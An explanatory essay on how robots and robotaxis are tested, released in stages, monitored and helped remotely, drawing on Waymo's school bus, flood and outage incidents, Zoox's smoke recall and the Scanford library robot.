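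To find new kinds of situation, a team needs ideas from outside sources, such as hospital injury reports. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark, which bases some of its scenarios on such reports. An AI model receives a description of a scene, sometimes with a picture, and judges whether an instruction is desirable. The researchers then compare its judgements with people's.

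Injury reports are useful because nobody at a robot company had to imagine the accidents in them. They cover only injuries serious enough to send people to hospital, so they leave out problems such as a robot blocking a pavement, and they include little about dangers that only robots create. Choromanski and colleagues add that the benchmark tests a model's answers, not its actions. A model may answer correctly that nobody should close a laptop on a pair of scissors and still control a robot that does it.

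Engineers can also extend the list with video generators. Waymo (2026) adapted Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive worlds, to simulate its cars' camera images and laser scanners' distance measurements. Engineers can change the car's route, rearrange the road and other traffic, or describe a scene in words. Examples include a tornado, an elephant and a pedestrian dressed as a Tyrannosaurus rex. Waymo says that Genie 3's training on a huge variety of videos lets the company simulate situations its fleet has never observed. It gives no figures on how well the cars' behaviour in these simulations matches their behaviour on the road.

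*StressDream* (2026) steers a video generator towards a mishap that someone has described in words, such as a collision, and checks whether the robot's planned movements could lead to it. This can reveal dangers that an ordinary generated video would leave out. The steering may also produce mishaps that could not happen in reality, so engineers need to check the results.

Generative models make it easier to add new situations to a simulation. In an older simulator, somebody has to build a model of an elephant before a simulated car can encounter one. Now an engineer can type "elephant", and a language model can suggest a hundred other things to try. But somebody still has to ask for the right scene, and dull scenes are as easy to overlook here as they were on Waymo's private test track. The generator also has to simulate the physical consequences correctly. A video model can produce a convincing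 picture of an office carpet but fail to predict that the carpet will stop a particular robot from standing up.

Waymo announced its generator in February 2026, before its cars had trouble with the highway construction zone in May and the fireworks in July. The company has not disclosed whether its engineers had simulated either situation. If they had not, they needed to simulate more scenes. If the cars had passed those scenes in simulation, then the simulation was wrong about how they would behave, which would be more worrying because adding scenes would not fix it.

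## What happens to the situations that no test found?

Customers and passers-by encounter the situations that trials and simulations missed. A *staged release* limits how many people encounter them at once. The company first deploys a few robots, or restricts where and when they run, and then lifts the limits step by step. The release is then a further round of testing, but most of the people involved never agreed to take part.

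### Which limits to lift first

For a pavement delivery robot, the steps might look like this.

| Step | What changes | What it may reveal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ten robots work in one district in dry daylight, each with an employee walking behind | Kerbs, gates and dogs that the simulator left out |
| 2 | The same robots work in rain and after dark | Reflections, wet sensors, people in dark clothes |
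| 3 | The employees stay away | Children who block the robot, thieves, strangers who help it |
| 4 | Robots start work in other districts | Different pavements, habits and events |
| 5 | The fleet grows | Robots that obstruct one another or all need help at once |

The employees stay through the first rain so that somebody can catch a robot that slips. But few people will kick a robot while an employee is watching, so removing the employees also changes the conditions and should be a separate step. If the company lifts two limits together and failures rise, it won't know which change caused the increase. The company expands last because growth makes every remaining fault happen more often.

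A step with no serious incidents is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If the robots run for t hours in total without a serious incident, the true rate could still be as high as 3/t, by the rule of three. If the fleet then becomes k times as large and runs for the same length of time, it accumulates kt hours and could have 3/t × kt = 3k serious incidents on average. So after a month without a serious incident, a fleet twice as large could average six in the next month, and one ten times as large could average thirty. The true rate is probably lower, but one month without a serious incident isn't enough to rule these numbers out.

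Crashes are too rare to guide such decisions, so the company also needs records of near misses, such as hard braking, people jumping aside, abandoned tasks and every time a stranger frees the robot. Visitors resolved most of Lindsey's collisions in the museum by pushing the robot, which a log of completed tours would not have shown. The company can find owners' workarounds, such as lifting cables off the floor, only by visiting them or by asking a few to leave the floor as it is for a day.

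Koopman wants companies to fix an edge case when they first see it, instead of waiting for an embarrassing news story. He points out that aviation would never have become so safe if engineers had waited for planes to crash. A commenter on his essay adds that for every Waymo stuck in floodwater, several others had probably driven through shallower water without trouble. Engineers could have learned of the problem from those earlier trips if they had looked for them.

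Before the first step of expansion, the company should write down what will halt it, because later there will be pressure to fill orders and satisfy investors. Sensible triggers include a serious injury, a fault that returns after a repair, and increasingly long waits for remote help. The Good–Turing estimate of the share of failures that are of a new kind should also be falling before the fleet grows. Some triggers are serious enough that the company should go back a step instead of pausing.

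### A school bus with its lights flashing

In Texas, like other US states, drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars sometimes stopped and then drove on while the arm was still out.

Waymo explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars have features that keep them from obstructing priority vehicles, including buses. Software released on 20 August, and widely installed by mid-September, changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. The software then sometimes classed a car waiting for a school bus as obstructing it, and the car moved off to clear the way. The features had not caused this before the update. An improvement to the predictions had broken the response to a situation familiar to American drivers. This is a good reason to repeat old tests after every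 update.

Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September. Engineers identified the cause in October, after the number of such events rose, and the company installed a fix in batches between 5 and 17 November. When it reported a recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December, all of them already had the new software. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions due to the fault. The last citation was on 14 November, presumably for a car that had not received the fix yet. A drawback of installing a repair in stages is that some cars keep driving with the fault in the meantime.

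Austin's school district has cameras on all 519 of its buses. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, a contractor filters the footage, and the district's police decide which cases deserve a citation. By 20 November the district had counted 19 illegal passes of its buses by Waymo's cars. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that five came after 5 November, when Waymo told the district that its software updates were in place. The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee they would obey the law. A district spokesperson told CBS News that Waymo refused (*NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*).

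In early December Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's transport, tried to help by providing a car park and seven buses from different manufacturers. Waymo tested two cars there for four hours, and the district's staff did whatever Waymo's engineers asked. "The unfortunate part is, after that, they had another two or three violations," Hafezizadeh said. This appears to be the attempt that *Wired* described in March 2026. By mid-January the district's total had reached 24 violations.

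Koopman suspects it didn't work because of *end-to-end learning*, in which engineers train one large system to turn sensor readings into driving, instead of building separate programs to recognise objects, predict movements and choose a path. He thinks this makes sophisticated behaviour easier to obtain, but that once such a system has learned an unwanted behaviour, it can be hard to work out which training data will remove it. He calls this speculation and says the question is still open.

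Simpler explanations also fit the records. Waymo attributed 12 citations to the fault it had repaired, but Austin alone had counted 19 violations, so at least seven had another cause or Waymo had not connected them with the fault. Several faults can produce the same violation, and repairing one leaves the others. In at least one of the January cases, a remote employee gave the car false information, which retraining the car would not prevent. Four hours with parked buses in a car park may also have lacked whatever confused the cars on a busy street, such as other drivers passing the bus.

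It takes time to find out whether a fix has worked. Twelve citations in 51 days is about one every four days, so roughly 13 days without one would have been fair evidence that the fix had some effect. Showing that the rate had fallen to a tenth of its earlier level would take more than four months without a citation.

On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the fix had been adequate. The agency said most of the incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix (Reuters, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*). But in Austin, at least 14 of the first 24 violations happened before 5 November 2025, so the agency is probably counting later incidents, incidents in other cities, or both.

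Waymo replies that it has received no citations since March 2026. At the earlier pace, Austin alone would have recorded around 25 violations in the roughly twenty weeks of school since then, so luck is not a plausible explanation. Waymo doesn't explain in its statement what eventually worked. It may have found better training data, added a rule or sent its cars along other streets. Without that explanation, engineers elsewhere who have the same problem can't learn from the repair.

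### Water and smoke

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. Its software detected that the water might be too deep to cross, but the software had no suitable response. The car slowed down and drove in, and the flood swept it away (The Washington Times, 2026).

Waymo reacted the same day by keeping its cars off fast roads when and where the risk of flooding was high. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes this as an interim remedy for 3,791 vehicles, which Waymo applied through weather controls and map changes while it developed a final one. A restriction like this takes effect at once and requires no training, but it protects the cars only where somebody can predict that water will collect.

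Restrictions can also be too narrow. The news aggregator Head Topics reports in *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix* that Waymo's cars drove into closed construction zones at least 13 times in five weeks, beginning in Phoenix in April 2026. Waymo restricted freeway driving, but in May its cars entered closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area.

The flood restriction also shows that Waymo can withdraw its cars from a situation within hours. It could have done so for school buses, but granting the district's request would have kept the cars off the road for more than eight hours every school day, including both rush hours. Keeping them off streets with scheduled bus stops for a few minutes at a time would have disrupted service much less, if the buses ran on time.

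On 20 June 2026, an empty Zoox robotaxi in Las Vegas drove into heavy smoke from a fire that crews were fighting. Its software failed to recognise the danger. The Next Web's *Amazon's Zoox recalls 105 robotaxis after one drove into heavy smoke* reports that nobody had put out cones to close off the scene. The car braked hard, tried to steer away and stopped, and a remote employee told it to reverse. Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026) reports that Zoox recalled its whole fleet of 105 vehicles. Zoox called the incident the only one of its kind.

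Zoox's cars had been running the software since 23 April, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026). They had one such event in about twelve weeks, but a fleet of Waymo's size would cover the same number of vehicle-days in less than two and a half days. A rate based on one event is extremely uncertain, and Las Vegas may have more or fewer fires than other cities. Still, it was much better for Zoox to find this fault with 105 cars than with 4,000.

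### Learning from robots at work

Companies often justify releasing robots early by pointing to what the robots will learn. In an older blog post, Waymo compares its software updates to giving one car a driving lesson that teaches the whole fleet. One of its examples is broken traffic lights at major San Francisco intersections, which Waymo says had already helped improve the cars.

Grannen, Pan and colleagues (2025) measured such learning in *Robot-Powered Data Flywheels*. For ten days, four hours a day, their robot Scanford photographed shelves in a library of Chinese, Japanese and Korean books at Stanford, and an AI model read the titles and shelf numbers. A program then compared the model's readings with the library's catalogue, so that people didn't have to label the pictures. It kept the 5,019 of 8,232 pictures in which the titles existed and stood in the right order, and the team trained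 the model further on those.

On 71 hand-labelled test pictures, the model's accuracy rose from 32.4 to 71.8 percent. It also got better at reading difficult text outside the library, from 24.8 to 46.6 percent in English and from 30.8 to 38.0 percent in Chinese. Meanwhile, the robot did work that the librarians estimated would have taken them 18.7 hours.

The first hour and a half of data produced most of the improvement. The filter may partly explain why later data added little, since it discards the pictures that the model read badly, which would have improved it most. The training did not improve the robot's driving. People had to put it back in the middle of an aisle 26 times, 12 of them on a single day when it worked among unusually low shelves. The team suspects that these shelves caused errors in its distance sensor. The low shelves were the main surprise of the two weeks, and more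 pictures of book spines would not have prepared the robot for them.

The essay *How Much Is Robot Deployment Data Worth?* argues that companies learn little from most of the robots they deploy. Customers want a robot that succeeds in at least 97 percent of attempts, often 99.9 percent. The easiest way to reach that rate is to narrow the task until little can vary, so the robot rarely encounters anything new. Useful failures also become rarer as the robot improves, and a single failure shows only one version of what went wrong. The essay gives the example of the Chinese company Xiaomi, which needed about four months to raise a robot's success rate at inserting nuts from 90.2 to 98 percent.

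The essay's argument applies best where mistakes have serious consequences. Scanford seems to be an exception, because it learned a great deal while working in a library. It started with a model that got only 32 percent of its test pictures right, which the library could tolerate because a misread title hurts nobody. A robotaxi can't start with a model that inaccurate. Even in the library, the benefit of learning on the job ran out quickly as the shelves became familiar.

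The essay names driving and homes as exceptions. Driving is valuable enough to justify collecting data almost indefinitely, although Tesla's millions of miles did not by themselves produce a car that needs no human involvement. Homes regularly present new situations, and when a household robot gets stuck, companies such as 1X and Weave Robotics can have a person operate it remotely, which also records how to do the job. But roads and homes are also where bystanders and owners are most exposed to a robot's mistakes while it is still learning.

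### Noticing trouble

However much the fleet has learned, a robot will eventually face a situation it has no good response to. It then has to notice this by itself.

One approach measures how much the camera picture differs from the training pictures. Agia's method monitors the robot's behaviour instead. Many learned policies plan a short series of movements, carry out some of them and plan again, so each plan overlaps with the one before. If the overlapping parts keep differing, the policy is probably about to fail. A policy can also do the wrong thing consistently, so a second monitor uses a vision-language model to check whether the task is progressing. Neither monitor needs examples of failure, which is essential for detecting failures that nobody has seen. But both could miss harm that doesn't disturb the task. For example, a robot might pass both checks if it moves a lamp smoothly to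 its new place while the cord pulls a pitcher off the table.

A monitor also raises false alarms. Suppose one task in 1,000 leads to a situation that the robot can't handle, and the monitor detects 95 percent of these but raises an alarm in 2 percent of ordinary tasks. In 100,000 tasks, it gives 95 useful alarms and 1,998 false ones, so more than 95 percent of its alarms are false. Engineers can make it less sensitive, but then it will miss more of the situations that the robot can't handle, and this trade-off gets worse as those situations become rarer.

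### When stopping does harm

A robot that detects a problem usually stops, but stopping may be the worst option in a lift doorway, on a railway crossing or in front of a fire station.

The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that a self-driving car blocked an ambulance at the scene of a shooting in Austin. A police officer got in and drove it into a parking garage within a minute and a half of arriving. Jay Blazek Crossley, who heads a Texas transport group, told the newspaper that officers had no way of doing this four years earlier. Waymo added manual control for emergency crews because they had asked for it. It works only if an officer is there and has time to move the car.

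In its July letter about emergency scenes, NHTSA also complained of blocked ambulances. Waymo reports that its cars encounter an active emergency vehicle about once every 100 miles, so they have many chances to block one.

The right response depends on where the robot is. At the edge of a fire scene, it should back out, and in the middle of a crossing, it should finish crossing before it stops. Waymo learned that emergency crews are more reassured when a car that has to turn round reverses first instead of rolling towards them. Designers can prepare a short list of such responses without knowing what will go wrong. A robot that fails to recognise the fire scene may also choose badly from the list, so companies want a person to be able to choose for it.

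### Asking a person for help

When a robot can't resolve a situation, companies use *remote assistance*, which is help from a person at a distance. The helper may answer a question, suggest a path or take over the controls. Koopman considers this help essential to safety, though executives tend to describe it as optional advice. He says that current robotaxis are a hybrid of computer and human driver. He thinks the hybrid is safe only if the car requests help when it needs it, the helper understands the scene and has the time and controls to resolve it, and there are protections against the helper's mistakes.

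Head Topics reports that during the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, stalled Waymos blocked streets and held up one emergency vehicle for 40 minutes. It also reports that the company shut down its service and had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand. These figures may be unreliable, because the same article misreports what a remote employee was asked in a school bus case.

During the outage, the cars did request confirmation when unsure, if anything too often. By Waymo's account, their requests at dark traffic lights piled up. Koopman worries mainly about overconfident cars that fail to request help, but the outage showed that excessive caution can also be dangerous if a thousand cars share it.

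The helpers could not keep up with the requests, which can happen quickly when cars ask more often. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 cars and 12 helpers, and each request takes one minute of a helper's time. On a normal day, each car asks once every two hours, so the helpers get about eight requests a minute and can answer 12. If the power fails and each car has to ask again after ten minutes of driving, the helpers can still release only 12 cars a minute. No more than 120 cars can then be moving at any time, and at least 880 are stopped in the street, waiting.

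To keep 900 cars moving, the company would need 90 helpers on duty, most of whom would have nothing to do on other days. It would be cheaper to reduce the number of answers the cars need, for example by letting one person confirm for a whole district that the lights are out. The company would have to set this up before an outage, and Koopman urges companies to plan for hurricanes and earthquakes as well, even if they have not been through one. An earthquake might also cut the mobile network, and then adding helpers would not solve the problem.

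More staff also wouldn't help if they couldn't move the car remotely. Company policy may forbid remote driving because a delay in the connection could cause a crash, and remote staff evidently couldn't help the cars that crews retrieved by hand. On the Fourth of July, flat batteries and gridlock also kept remote staff from moving some of Waymo's cars.

The helper's understanding is harder to judge, because live video may not show everything they need to know. Koopman gives the example of a person lying on the ground near the car. The helper may need to replay the last minute to see whether the car hit the person or the person tripped, while traffic builds up behind. He estimates that understanding the situation can take tens of seconds or longer.

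One of the violations in Austin followed a remote helper's mistake, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the federal board that investigates transport accidents. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo stopped for a school bus that was picking up pupils with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An employee in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Four human drivers had already passed the bus illegally, which may have made the scene look normal, and a fifth did so after the Waymo. The board has not yet determined the cause.

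The car had correctly stopped, detected its own uncertainty and sent a good question, but one wrong word in the reply undid all of that. Koopman describes a similar danger with traffic lights. A car that requests help because it can't tell whether a light is red has no way to catch a wrong answer.

But a car that requests help usually has some evidence about the answer already. Suppose its software puts the chance that the signals are active at 95 percent, and helpers answer such questions wrongly 2 percent of the time. A helper will answer "No" if the signals are active and the helper is wrong (0.95 × 0.02 = 0.019), or if they are off and the helper is right (0.05 × 0.98 = 0.049). After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is therefore 0.019 / (0.019 + 0.049), or about 28 percent, which is far too high to drive past children. The car should wait or ask someone else. Waymo has not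 published how certain its car was.

A rule that two people must agree before a car passes a possible school bus would delay the car by a few seconds each time. It would help less if both people looked at the same blurred picture, since they would tend to make the same mistake. It would also double the demand for helpers during a surge.

Koopman goes too far when he writes that every driverless car incident in the news is a failure of one of his four conditions. The cars that moved off to make way for school buses arguably failed to ask for help, but their software had detected no uncertainty, and the sensible fix was to correct its priorities. His conditions are more useful for testing a company's plans before release. Makers of household robots should add privacy to them, because a person helping a robot needs to see the scene, which may be someone's bedroom.

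### Who pays for the lessons

Unlike robotaxi passengers, the children who cross in front of a school bus and the people around them who do extra work did not choose to ride in a robotaxi. Austin's school district supplied buses, staff and a car park to help Waymo repair its product. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Atlanta's schools urged bus drivers to take extra care when they see a Waymo near a stop. Both districts asked the company not to offer rides while pupils travel to and from school.

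Waymo responds that bystanders also benefit. It says its cars deal safely with thousands of school buses a week and do so better than human drivers. Human drivers do set a low standard, since Austin's cameras record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year. But a fair comparison requires knowing how often each kind of driver meets a stopped bus, and the company's statements don't include that.

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo in Santa Monica hit a child who ran into the road near her school from behind a double-parked car. She had minor injuries. Waymo says that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact, and that its model predicts an attentive human driver would have hit her at 14 mph. The difference is impressive if the model is right, but the comparison assumes that the human would also have been driving at 17 mph past a school with children and a crossing guard nearby.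 NHTSA is investigating how the cars are meant to behave in such places, which may matter more than how fast they brake.

If Waymo's cars prevent as many injuries as the crash figures suggest, keeping them off the road until they are perfect would also hurt people who never agreed to it. That is a good reason to release the cars, but a weaker reason to let them drive past schools at half past seven in the morning with a known fault, because the company could have avoided those streets at those hours and kept most of the benefit.

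People can weigh such harms only if they hear about them, and the reporting rules cover robots unevenly. In the United States, NHTSA has required companies since 2021 to report crashes that involve driverless cars. Vehicle makers must also report safety defects, even if nobody has crashed. The public knows the details of the school bus, flood and smoke cases largely because of that rule. But a company has to report a defect only after it decides that it has one. If a car delays an ambulance without touching anything, the delay does not count as a crash. Injuries to test drivers fall under workplace rules, which Engadget describes as narrow.

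Motor vehicle rules generally don't cover delivery robots on the pavement, so what their operators must report depends largely on the state or city where they operate. Makers of household robots must tell the federal Consumer Product Safety Commission about defects that could seriously injure someone. A defect that only leads a robot to ruin a carpet or frighten a dog is unlikely to meet that standard, and a near miss that the owner never noticed may not appear in any public record.

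Austin could count the violations because it had put cameras on its buses in 2024, mainly to catch human drivers. In most homes, the only detailed record of what a robot did belongs to the robot's manufacturer.
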